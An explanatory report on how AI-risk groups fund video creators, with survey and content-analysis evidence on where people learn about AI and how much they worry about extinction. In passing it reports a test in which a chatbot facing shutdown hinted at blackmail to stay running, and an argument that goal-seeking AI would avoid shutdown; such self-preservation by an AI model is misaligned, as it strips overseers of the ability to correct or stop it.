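# Warning the public about AI: what people learn from video creators, and whether alarm persuades or backfires

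## Why groups that warn about AI turned to video creators

Since 2025, several organisations that regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human survival have paid or trained video creators to explain that threat to people who do not follow AI research or policy. A creator is a person or small team who publishes to their own audience on YouTube, TikTok, a podcast feed or a similar platform. Such platforms, where individuals publish without an editor's approval, are called new media. The organisations justify the spending by citing an "awareness gap", claiming that the public has either not heard of the AI risks they consider most serious or has heard of them without taking them in. Critics doubt that the danger is real, that the gap exists, or that frightening people about the danger is wise.

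The term "AI risk" covers several kinds of harm. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual scenario involves superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which pursues aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Misuse means using AI to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. The term also covers job losses, harm to children who use chatbots, and bias, meaning systems that treat some groups worse than others, for instance in hiring. Experts disagree about how large all these problems are, and about whether existential risk is real.

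Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026. They think such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The British campaign group ControlAI argues on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method to contain or control it. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since a researcher can reject talk of imminent doom and still want governments to prepare for a later one. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Post that money pouring into opposing AI camps has polarised the field just when the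 technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### From laboratories and open letters to video

For about a decade, the people most worried about existential risk focused mainly on institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously. This funding also produced trained people who found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. Some of these donors, including Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

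*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits safety researchers inside the leading companies with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It also reports a worry that companies might engage in "safetywashing", pointing to such research while they carry on building more powerful models. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, concluded from his earlier career in environmental policy that campaigners should neither trust an industry nor let it set the narrative. His argument for going to the public assumes only that companies will not restrain themselves without outside pressure, so it would apply even if people already knew about the risks of AI.

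When advocates did address the public, they mostly used open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on AI developers to pause work for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such letters get their authority from the people who sign them, and most people hear of them only through traditional outlets (newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies, including their websites), where editors decide how much of the argument to include.

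In 2024, the Future of Life Institute offered $50,000 in prizes for creative material that explained superintelligence and its risks (*Announcing Superintelligence Imagined*, 2024). Anyone could enter, in almost any medium. Entrants did not need an audience, however, so even a good film could reach too few people to inform the public.

The programmes of 2025 and after put far more weight on the audience, for several reasons and with different aims. Trazzi (2025), in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, argued that advocates had neglected short videos, so most outreach went to viewers of long YouTube videos and missed younger people who get their information from TikTok. He hoped mainly to find recruits for AI safety work among the 150 million TikTok users in Britain and the United States. In the same year, Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, planned a three-month fellowship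 for 20 creators. It called the idea "attention arbitrage" because a dollar spent on video seemed to buy far more viewing time than a dollar spent on most awareness campaigns. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He decided that research on the subject had become plentiful and that the field now lacked people who could explain it.

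These aims call for different measures of success. Recruiting can succeed if only a handful of viewers in a million change careers, but a campaign for a law needs many people to change their minds, or at least to care more about the issue.

### The programmes and their terms

ControlAI buys individual videos from creators who already have a following. The group, founded and run by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category that lets an organisation lobby freely. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science channel. The appeal is audience size, since a single paid collaboration reached an audience hundreds of times larger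 than all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined. Creators need not share the sponsor's view. Green said in a statement that he takes the various positions on AI seriously but personally leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

The Future of Life Institute gives grants instead, through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. On the program's page, the institute says it does this because "public awareness and understanding remains limited". It looks for creators who already have followers or an idea for reaching new audiences, and it especially wants people who will cover AI regularly. Suitable projects range from a daily TikTok news account to a short series on jobs within an existing educational channel. Successful applicants must disclose the institute's support in a way that suits their platform. The accelerator launched in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April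 2026. Its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

In September 2026 the institute changed its priorities to favour videos about the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents from advanced AI, and the possible loss of control over such systems. Creators can use the first two topics to talk to viewers who find extinction far-fetched.

Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started the Frame Fellowship to train communicators because they thought AI safety had too few who could win an audience outside its own circle (Singh, 2026, *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*). The first call, *The Frame Fellowship* (2025), offered ten storytellers eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. More than 150 people applied, and 11 took part from January to March 2026. The terms required 60% of what fellows published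 in those weeks to deal with AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so fellows did not have to talk about extinction.

By Singh's count, the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content, and 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later received funding, contracts or partnerships from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and other groups. A fellow's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, names ControlAI as a partner of the fellowship, so ControlAI helped train creators and then employed some of them.

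Frame's second cohort began on 7 September 2026 and runs until 15 November. Frame's announcement, *Meet the Fellows* (2026), introduces 14 people, including a former CNBC correspondent and a software engineer who is leaving Oracle to make technical explainers. The programme now lasts ten weeks and has two tracks. Singh had earlier advertised an "Amplifier" track, which places fellows with AI safety organisations to spread those organisations' messages. Several of the new fellows have such a placement. One will turn research by the Center for AI Safety into popular videos. Others have chosen subjects that have little to do with extinction, such as AI-enabled fraud.

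In July 2026, nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a conference centre in Berkeley, California, for a month-long camp named Plz Don't Kill Us. They lived rent-free and had to post one video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with existential risk, paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* (2026), the organisers tried hard to persuade fellows that they did not have to post about AI. They hoped to befriend creators who might build large audiences and whom they could call on later. Yet the reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously. This is one person's observation, not a systematic count, and Transformer's publisher runs a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI. Still,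 it suggests that a programme can shape what creators publish without any rule about content.

### The awareness gap and its parts

Miotti gave the best-known justification for the strategy in the Post's article. "There's this massive awareness gap with the public," he said, adding that a big way the public, himself included, takes in information is "new media from creators". He was making two claims that researchers can test, that the public is unaware of AI's risks and that it learns from creators. The strategy also assumes that telling people will change something, which he did not say.

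Opinion polls bear directly on the claim that the public does not know about the risk from AI, but a poll about awareness can measure several different things. People may never have heard that AI could cause extinction, they may have heard it and thought it unlikely, or they may believe it and still care more about their rent. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, reported that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. That ranking is closer to a measure of salience than of knowledge. Researchers use "salience" for how high people rank an issue among all the problems they care about, which is different from whether they say they are worried when a pollster asks. Information can help when people haven't heard of a risk, but it may do little when they know about it and rank it low.

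The video essayist CJ the X, a mentor at the Berkeley camp who has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the problem is distrust instead. CJ says AI safety advocates live close to Silicon Valley and use AI more than anyone else CJ knows, so people who resent the industry resent them too. If CJ is right, a more likeable messenger might help where more facts would not, which would be a different reason to hire creators from Miotti's.

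To investigate whether people learn about AI from creators, researchers can use surveys that ask people where they get their news, content analyses that sort a sample of videos or articles by what is in them, and audience records that show how often and for how long people watched. None of these shows that a viewer learned anything, and Miotti's own viewing habits are weak evidence about everyone else's.

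The belief that telling people will change something depends on the most steps. ControlAI holds that common knowledge of the threat is essential to preventing it, and it helps people write to their representatives. A viewer has to watch a video, be convinced, and write to a lawmaker, who then has to read the message and act on it. By ControlAI's count, citizens have sent more than 195,000 messages through its tools. The last step looks weak so far. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in only about five to ten of the more than 100 parliamentarians who back the group's campaign. Most of the supporters seem to have come from direct briefings. The estimate covers only the direct effect of the emails, though, and the emails may also make lawmakers more willing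 to accept a briefing.

Randomised experiments provide the best evidence on whether watching a video convinces people. Researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group and then compare that group with people who did not see it. A pre-post study, which questions the same people before and after they watch, is easier to run, but without a comparison group researchers cannot isolate the cause of a change. Experiments can also detect a backfire, where a message has the opposite of its intended effect rather than no effect.

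### Frightening, alarmist and sensational messages

Creators and their sponsors also have to choose which aspect of AI risk to stress, a choice called framing. Janet Oganah, a fellow in Frame's first cohort whose audience is about 70% women, presents AI mainly as a matter of work and jobs. Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Researchers can learn little about one of these framings by testing the other.

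A frightening message can be accurate, as when a doctor tells a patient that a tumour is malignant. Psychologists call a message a fear appeal when it describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. An alarmist message states more danger or more certainty than its evidence supports. A sensational title, image or story is one chosen to excite attention, whether or not it is accurate.

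At a Frame event, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described a video he had made about one of Anthropic's experiments, where a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might use blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit. The new title is sensational. Whether it is also alarmist depends on what that detail supports and whether viewers come away believing that a chatbot tried to kill someone outside a test.

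The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is the reverse case, because its wording is dry but it claims more danger than the evidence supports if the sceptics are right about extinction. People who disagree about the probability of extinction will therefore disagree about which warnings are alarmist, however carefully they define the word. An experiment on viewers cannot settle that dispute, but it can measure how much a message frightens them and what they do next.

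## Where people hear about AI, and what they hear there

Andrea Miotti's remark about "new media from creators" is partly a claim about media habits. Pollsters measure those habits every year, but they mostly ask about news in general. Content analyses focus more directly on AI but don't measure who saw the content, so testing Miotti's claim requires combining both kinds of evidence.

### News on video platforms

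In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, 52% television, and 51% news organisations' own websites and apps. This was the first year in which the networks led. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford University, took these figures from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each.

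The networks lead mainly because television and news sites have declined. Use of the networks for news rose three points over the past year but remains below its 2021 level. In 2021, 56% of people used the networks for news, 64% used television and 63% used news sites, according to Press Gazette (2026), a trade publication for journalists. Television and news sites have since lost 12 points each. But people do rely on the networks more than they used to. About 30% now name them as their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% use nothing else for news, twice the share in 2020.

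Where people get their news depends heavily on age. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% get their news mainly from social media, video networks or AI chatbots, which is more than 30 points above any other main source. Television is still the main source for people aged 45 and over.

Video accounts for most of the change. In a given week, 77% of respondents watch news video online. Press Gazette reports from the same data that 69% watch it on social media or video networks, up 14 points since 2021, while 23% watch it on publishers' own sites. The institute also found that 43% of respondents use Facebook for news in any form, including text, while 34% use YouTube, 26% Instagram and 20% TikTok.

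The use of TikTok for news varies widely by country. More than half of respondents in Thailand and Kenya use it this way, but only 10% do in the United States and 7% in Britain, the two countries whose 150 million TikTok users Trazzi hoped to reach. Those users make up more than a third of the two countries' combined population, so most of them probably open the app for other reasons. This may help an advocate. Most users of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook say they generally see news there only while they are online for something else, so a clip about AI can reach people who would never look for one, though they can also swipe past it immediately.

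YouGov collected all these numbers through online surveys, which, as the institute acknowledges, slightly overstate people's use of online sources. The video questions also measure only whether people watched in a given week, not for how long, so someone who watches the television news every evening counts the same as someone who saw a single ten-second clip on Instagram. The institute thinks television may still be ahead in minutes watched.

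### Creators and traditional outlets

News videos on platforms such as YouTube can come from traditional outlets like the BBC as well as from creators, and the Reuters Institute cannot tell how much of this video comes from established newsrooms. The 54% figure is therefore a rough upper limit for Miotti's point about news, and the institute's separate questions on creators are a better guide.

In the week before the survey, 27% of respondents came across news from creators who focus on news. The share rises to 46% when counting creators who mostly entertain but sometimes discuss current affairs, such as Penguinz0, a YouTuber who first became known for gaming. The higher figure fits the advocates' strategy better, since ControlAI has sponsored a science channel as well as news commentators. But it could still miss some viewers, because someone who watches SciShow to learn about volcanoes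 may not think of it as news and would then answer "no" despite having seen a sponsored episode about AI.

Very few people have replaced newspapers and broadcasters with creators. Only 13% of respondents say that news-focused creators meet most or all of their news needs, and only 3% say that they meet all of them. People who get news from creators use more traditional media than the average respondent does. This weakens one argument for paying creators, that they reach an audience journalists have lost. But that comparison is an average over everyone who follows creators, and a substantial minority of them could still see little other news. The institute classes 25% of its respondents, up from 16% in 2021, as casual users, who typically look at news once a week and have little or no interest in it. The average doesn't show how many of these casual users follow creators, which matters to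 advocates worried about an awareness gap.

*The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) reports how often Americans say they get information from "independent creators or influencers" on each of four subjects: local issues, national issues, culture and entertainment, and health and wellness. The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, the American Press Institute and two university journalism programmes, interviewed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in February 2026. The margin of error for the whole sample of 2,101 is 3.9 percentage points.

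The widely repeated result is that 57% get news from influencers at least sometimes. That figure includes anyone who follows an influencer on any of the four subjects, and for many people the subject is pop culture or fitness. The share is 44% for national issues, where a story about AI policy or risk would most naturally fall. Republic World's *Teens Embrace Social Media and Influencers for News but Remain Skeptical* gives 43% for adults alone.

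| Age | Any of the four subjects, at least sometimes | National issues, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 81% | 57% |
| 18–34 | 63% | 50% |
| 35–49 | 58% | 45% |
| 50–64 | about half | 38% |
| 65 and over | about half | 39% |
| All | 57% | 44% |

Teenagers stand out much less when the question is limited to national issues, and people over 65 are only 18 points behind them. So creators also reach older people. But the project defined an influencer very broadly, as someone who shares opinions or updates on anything from politics to fashion, whether or not the respondent knows them personally and whether or not they are a professional journalist. This definition would include a newspaper columnist with a busy Instagram account, or a cousin who often shares opinions.

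Daily news habits look more traditional. Among Americans aged 13 and over, 46% get news from television or streaming at least once a day, 41% from news sites and apps, and 37% from social media. Podcasts, which advocates also sponsor and appear on, are a daily news source for 13%, and 56% never use them for news.

### Watching what one does not trust

Many people use sources they rate as unreliable. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 37% say they trust most news most of the time, but only 22% say this of news on social media and 20% of answers from AI chatbots. The Media Insight Project found that 17% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in local news, 14% in national news, 7% in news from independent creators and 5% in news from chatbots.

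The marketing group Stagwell reports a starker contrast for the United States. In its poll, 66% of Americans turn to social media for news, but only 35% trust the links and stories they find there and 32% trust social media influencers, the lowest figure for any of the eleven sources listed. By comparison, 62% trust national television news. Stagwell gives no sample size or dates, and it asked whether people had *ever* used social media to seek out news, which is easy to say yes to. The poll is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap, though the gap runs in the same direction as in the other two polls.

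The Reuters Institute suggests that people rely on sources they distrust because it is convenient, since they come across news on platforms they had already opened for something else. That is plausible, but the wording of the questions also explains part of the result. The category "social media influencers" includes cranks and salesmen, so people can distrust it as a whole while trusting the few creators they actually watch.

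The Media Insight Project's data support this reading. When it asked people about the influencers they themselves follow, 22% said these influencers did extremely or very well at getting the facts right and another 50% said somewhat well, which is close to how people rated local news organisations. The Reuters Institute similarly found that respondents as a whole rated traditional outlets above creators on trustworthiness and impartiality, but those who get news from creators preferred creators on every quality it asked about. Stagwell's respondents ranked influencers last, but they were twice as likely to trust "independent outlets" more than mainstream ones (39%) as to trust them less (19%). Stagwell gave podcasts, blogs, newsletters and social media accounts as examples of independent outlets.

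For a group that sponsors videos, trust in a particular channel therefore matters more than trust in social media generally. But people naturally think well of creators they chose to follow, and their good opinion of a creator's usual work may not carry over to a paid segment about superintelligence. Half of the Media Insight Project's respondents said it was extremely or very important that influencers be open about sponsored content, while only 10% said the same about the number of followers. The Future of Life Institute's rule that grantees disclose its support is consistent with what audiences say they want.

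The project found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in their confidence in influencers, and about 57% of each get news from them. But Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have a great deal of confidence in national news (22% to 9%) and local news (25% to 14%). A campaign that needs votes from both parties therefore has some reason to prefer influencers to newsrooms, even if few people in either party trust influencers a great deal.

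### From news in general to AI

A person can get news from YouTube without learning anything about AI there. YouTube's recommendations depend on what each user watches, so two people who both call it their main source of news may see entirely different videos. Surveys of news sources show that a video about AI could reach a large share of the public, but they don't show whether one has.

Pollsters can ask how people follow a single subject, as the Reuters Institute did in late March 2026 when it asked Americans for the best way to follow the war in Iran. People under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to choose social media and video networks, and about half as likely to choose television. About as many of the younger group were not following the war at all as relied mainly on news sites. A similar question about AI would bear directly on Miotti's claim. The institute's main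 2026 survey asked people to judge the coverage of six long-running stories, including immigration, climate change and the cost of living, but AI was not among them.

AI would be harder to ask about than a war, because people can form a view of it without any journalist or creator. *AI Assistants Are Rewriting Communication, Trust, and Work*, a survey from the University of South Carolina's AI Public Opinion Tracker, reports that 52% of American adults had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work or study by December 2025. Workers in creative and knowledge industries were 16 to 17 points more likely than average to have done so, and 58% of them had heard "a great deal" about AI, against an average of 42%. They may hear about it from colleagues and employers, or they may read more about technology. The survey doesn't show which.

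The South Carolina researchers think that many people have come to equate ChatGPT with AI. If so, direct experience teaches people about some risks much better than others. Anyone who uses a chatbot for a month will probably catch it inventing a fact, and may start to wonder about their own job, but they won't see a system that resists human control. Advocates could say that this is why people need to hear about such systems from someone else. A sceptic could answer that daily use gives people a more accurate picture than a frightening video does.

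Chatbots can also be a source of information about AI. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people, and 16% of those under 35, use them for news each week. The overall figure was 7% a year earlier. Use was flat in the United States and Britain, and the British figure of 4% was the lowest of all 48 markets. In the Media Insight Project's survey, two-thirds of Americans never got news from a chatbot. These numbers probably understate how often people ask chatbots about AI, since someone who asks ChatGPT whether it will take their job may not regard the answer as news.

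Friends and family are another source, and 86% of Stagwell's respondents trust them, well ahead of every other source on its list. If someone brings up a creator's video at dinner, a survey would record the others at the table as having learned from friends or family, not from the video. People have also been hearing about rebellious machines from novels and films since long before YouTube existed. A good survey on where people learned about AI would have to offer all of these as answers, along with school and work, and would still depend on people's unreliable memory of where they picked up an idea. One 28-year-old British woman told the Reuters Institute's researchers that she had known she got some news from Instagram but had not realised how much she relied on it.

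### Chatbots and health on five channels

Researchers use content analysis to find out what people would hear on these channels. They define categories such as "mentions a risk to privacy" and count how many items fall into each. For samples of tens of thousands of items, a language model now does most of the sorting, and people check a small part of it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how news articles, press releases about research, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only in discussions of using them for health. They searched for English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 that contained at least one health term and one term for language models, and found 62,783. They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove items that did not really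 discuss using language models in health, such as complaints about students "abusing" ChatGPT. This left 21,773 items: 12,054 Reddit posts, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos, 2,254 news articles and 634 press releases. The TikTok data end in August 2024 because of a fault in TikTok's research interface.

The researchers measured tone with a program that counts emotional words and scores each text from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. Every channel except news was positive on average, YouTube and TikTok most of all, and the overall tone grew more positive over the two years. Speakers on the two video platforms also sounded more certain, using more words like "never" and "definitely" and fewer like "maybe" and "perhaps".

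Zhou and colleagues conclude that public discussion lacks a thorough account of the risks. This is a fair summary of TikTok and Reddit, where risks to relationships between patients and carers, for instance, came up in only 3.3% of videos and 6.2% of posts. YouTube was quite different, and its videos mentioned some risks about as often as news articles did. Risks to the quality of information, such as made-up facts or bias, appeared in 76.1% of YouTube videos and 78.9% of news articles, compared with 56.8% of press releases. Risks to individuals, such as relying too much on a chatbot or losing one's job, appeared in 61.9% of YouTube videos and 61.5% of news articles.

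YouTube videos explained how the technology works most often. The researchers checked whether each item said that a language model generates text from probabilities, without real understanding, instead of looking up an answer. They found this explanation in 31.0% of YouTube videos but in less than 3% of items on every other channel, including 0.2% on TikTok. If a sponsor wants to pay for long explanatory videos, YouTube already has an audience that is used to them.

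Length probably explains a good part of this. The median YouTube video in the sample had 3,228 spoken words and the median TikTok video had 228, so a YouTuber had about 14 times as many words to mention a risk. The researchers recorded only whether a risk came up, so a lecturer who spent one sentence of an hour on invented citations scored the same as one who spent the whole hour on them. News articles do better relative to their length. Their median was 898 words, and they mentioned risks about as often as YouTube videos more than three times as long.

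News also put AI in a wider context more often than YouTube or TikTok did. Zhou and colleagues distinguished "episodic" items, which deal with a particular case or event, from "thematic" ones, which give social or political context, though an item could be both. They found a thematic element in 31.5% of news articles, 11.6% of YouTube videos and 7.1% of TikTok videos. More than a quarter of TikTok videos dealt with chatbots as therapy, and 22.7% with chatbots as emotional company, which the professional channels covered less. Work came up in all three sources, and on TikTok the discussion was often personal. One user asked ChatGPT for a set of knee exercises and then remarked on being "officially out of a job".

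The study also measured how much people talk about AI as if it were human. For each sentence that named an AI system, the researchers blanked out the name and had another language model estimate the probability that a human pronoun ("he", "she") or a non-human one ("it") belonged in the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so zero means that both fit equally well and a positive score means that the human pronoun fits better. Most items on every channel scored below zero. Scores ranged most widely on TikTok and Reddit, where some users wrote that a chatbot cared about them.

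In a check on 100 items, the model's risk labels reached an F1 score of 0.74 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that human coders agree with and the share of the human coders' labels that the model finds. The model therefore makes a fair number of mistakes, which could easily erase a difference of two or three points between channels but could hardly produce the gap between YouTube and TikTok.

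The results provide little evidence about warnings of extinction. The researchers sorted risks with a scheme designed for public health, which has no category for human extinction or loss of control over AI. Their filter kept items about *using* chatbots for health, and people who make such videos tend to like chatbots. The sample also ends in December 2024, before ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Frame Fellowship began funding creators on any significant scale. It is most useful for showing what content about using chatbots for health looked like when advocates were not paying for it. The short videos in the sample were cheerful and contained little about danger.

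A count of videos also doesn't show what people watch, because each video counts once however many people watched it, and a platform's recommendations determine who sees which. Zhou and colleagues worked from transcripts, so they left out images and on-screen text, which may be all a hurried viewer notices. They justify their interest in content with agenda-setting theory, which holds that the media influence which issues people think about more than what people think. This is close to what advocates hope for when they talk about salience. But the theory concerns effects on audiences. Testing it for AI would require questioning or observing viewers, because the videos alone can't show whether viewers reached the part about risk, believed it, or remembered it.

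### AI risks in the news

If creators are supposed to fill a gap left by journalists, it helps to know what journalists have reported. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language online news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers found the articles by searching a large news database for 41 terms related to AI. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise every negative effect in them. It identified at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles.

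About half of those articles (50.6%) reported what the researchers call societal risks. The largest share of these were economic harms such as job losses, followed by deception and manipulation, especially in politics. Legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9% of the articles, cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI in 14.2%, and content safety risks, which include sexual images and violent material, in 8.3%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

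Existential risk was a minor theme in the coverage. The 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of everything the researchers collected. Their category was also fairly broad, covering loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict as well as human extinction. Advocates who consider existential risk the most serious danger can point out that economic harms alone appeared in 25.3% of the articles, more than three times as often, and that a reader could follow the news for years and rarely come across existential risk. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched would reply that 7.2% is plenty, and that journalists were right to give more room to harms that had already happened. Each side is judging the coverage by its own estimate of the danger, which can't be derived from a count of articles.

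The number is also imprecise, because GPT-4o's sorting scored an F1 of only 0.60 against human coders across all categories. The researchers therefore reported just the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of what the human coders found. Even in some of those, a third or more of the items it picked did not belong by the human coders' standard.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), used a different scheme and got much better agreement with human coders, with an F1 of 0.90. They sorted the negative effects described in 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven types of risk. For every type except privacy and security, chi-square tests showed differences between countries in how often it appeared that were larger than chance would easily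 explain.

Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, took up more of the coverage in Australia (38.6%) and Britain (38.0%) than in the United States (31.1%). Israel had the most coverage of discrimination (25.9%) and India had the least (15.5%). Differences this large suggest that people in different countries have been hearing somewhat different things about AI, and that a survey result from Britain may not hold in the United States or India.

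"AI system safety, failures and limitations", the type closest to the advocates' main concern, accounted for 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones. It covers both AI that might escape human control and AI that is merely unreliable, so a story about a chatbot with weak guardrails counts the same as one about the end of civilisation. This breadth probably explains why its share is so much larger than the 7.2% for existential risks in the other study.

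The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted for the six-country study and 26.2% for the larger one, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Both samples therefore lean towards free news, which may be closer to what most people read but leaves out much of the specialist and financial press. Neither sample includes television broadcasts. Both end in October 2024, so they cannot show whether journalists have covered existential risk more since then.

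The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Right-biased outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 40.2% for right-centre outlets and 36.7% for left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets reported more often than left-biased ones on malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and on discrimination and toxicity (36.1% against 24.9%).

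The higher figure for discrimination reflects conservative journalists writing about chatbots that lean against conservatives, and about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of color, rather than taking up the usual complaints about biased algorithms. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. On malicious use, conservative outlets worried about a government that would make AI "woke", while left-biased outlets worried about AI that would spread far-right conspiracy theories. A creator who warns everybody about "AI bias" would be talking to two audiences who already have opposite examples in mind.

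In the system safety category, left-biased outlets wrote mostly about products that did not work as they should, while right-biased outlets wrote mostly about AI that might wipe out humanity or take control of it. In the 27-country study, existential risks also appeared more often in right-biased outlets (9.1% of articles) than in left-biased ones (6.8%). That gap is small given how rough the labels are, and right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles in the six-country study. Still, these results don't support the idea that conservative readers in particular had not come across the argument about extinction.

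## What the public knows and worries about: the surveys behind the awareness gap

Journalists wrote little about human extinction in the years up to late 2024, but people could still have known about the idea. How aware the public is depends on whether awareness means having heard of AI, understanding roughly how it works, having come across the argument that it could wipe out humanity, thinking that outcome likely, or ranking AI among the most important problems of the day. Almost everyone has heard of AI, but in one American poll only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues.

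### Hearing of AI and understanding it

In a University of South Carolina survey in December 2025, 96% of American adults said they had heard of AI, and 90% knew of particular tools such as ChatGPT. In the *Public engagement survey 2025/2026* by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 97% of British adults had heard of AI, and 56% had used AI that produces human-like text or speech. These results don't contradict ControlAI and its allies, who don't claim that people have never heard of AI.

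Understanding is harder to measure, because pollsters often ask people to rate their own knowledge. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who uses chatbots every day could honestly say this without knowing how companies train them. People appear less knowledgeable when tested. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by the Pew Research Center, a US pollster, in which few people could accurately identify AI in everyday situations.

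Advocates have a more abstract kind of knowledge in mind than spotting AI in everyday life. Their case depends on the point that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it reach that goal. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, explains this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Coming across the extinction argument

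Pollsters can't easily find out who has already heard that AI could end humanity, because asking people also tells them. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it favours the advocates. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at online search trends and found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. But searches are a weak measure of awareness, because someone who hears about AI extinction from a headline or a video has no need to look it up.

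In a June poll in several countries by Public First, a London research firm, many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety (GZERO Media, 2026). They may have got the idea from *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues think films like this give people a reference point but also make the real argument about losing control of AI look like a film plot.

The most direct evidence comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Even if some exaggerated, most Americans had probably heard that AI companies had misgivings about AI. The question doesn't show how many had heard the reasons for those misgivings.

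### How many people think extinction likely

The number of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people instead chose the most likely causes from a list. The research group Rethink Priorities, whose 2023 results Wilson quotes, limited its question to the next 50 years. A poll commissioned by Politico, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), used several levels of risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports how many voters think extinction is likely.

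Other pollsters asked how concerned people were, including Fox News in *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* and Quinnipiac University in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, YouGov asked about technology in general.

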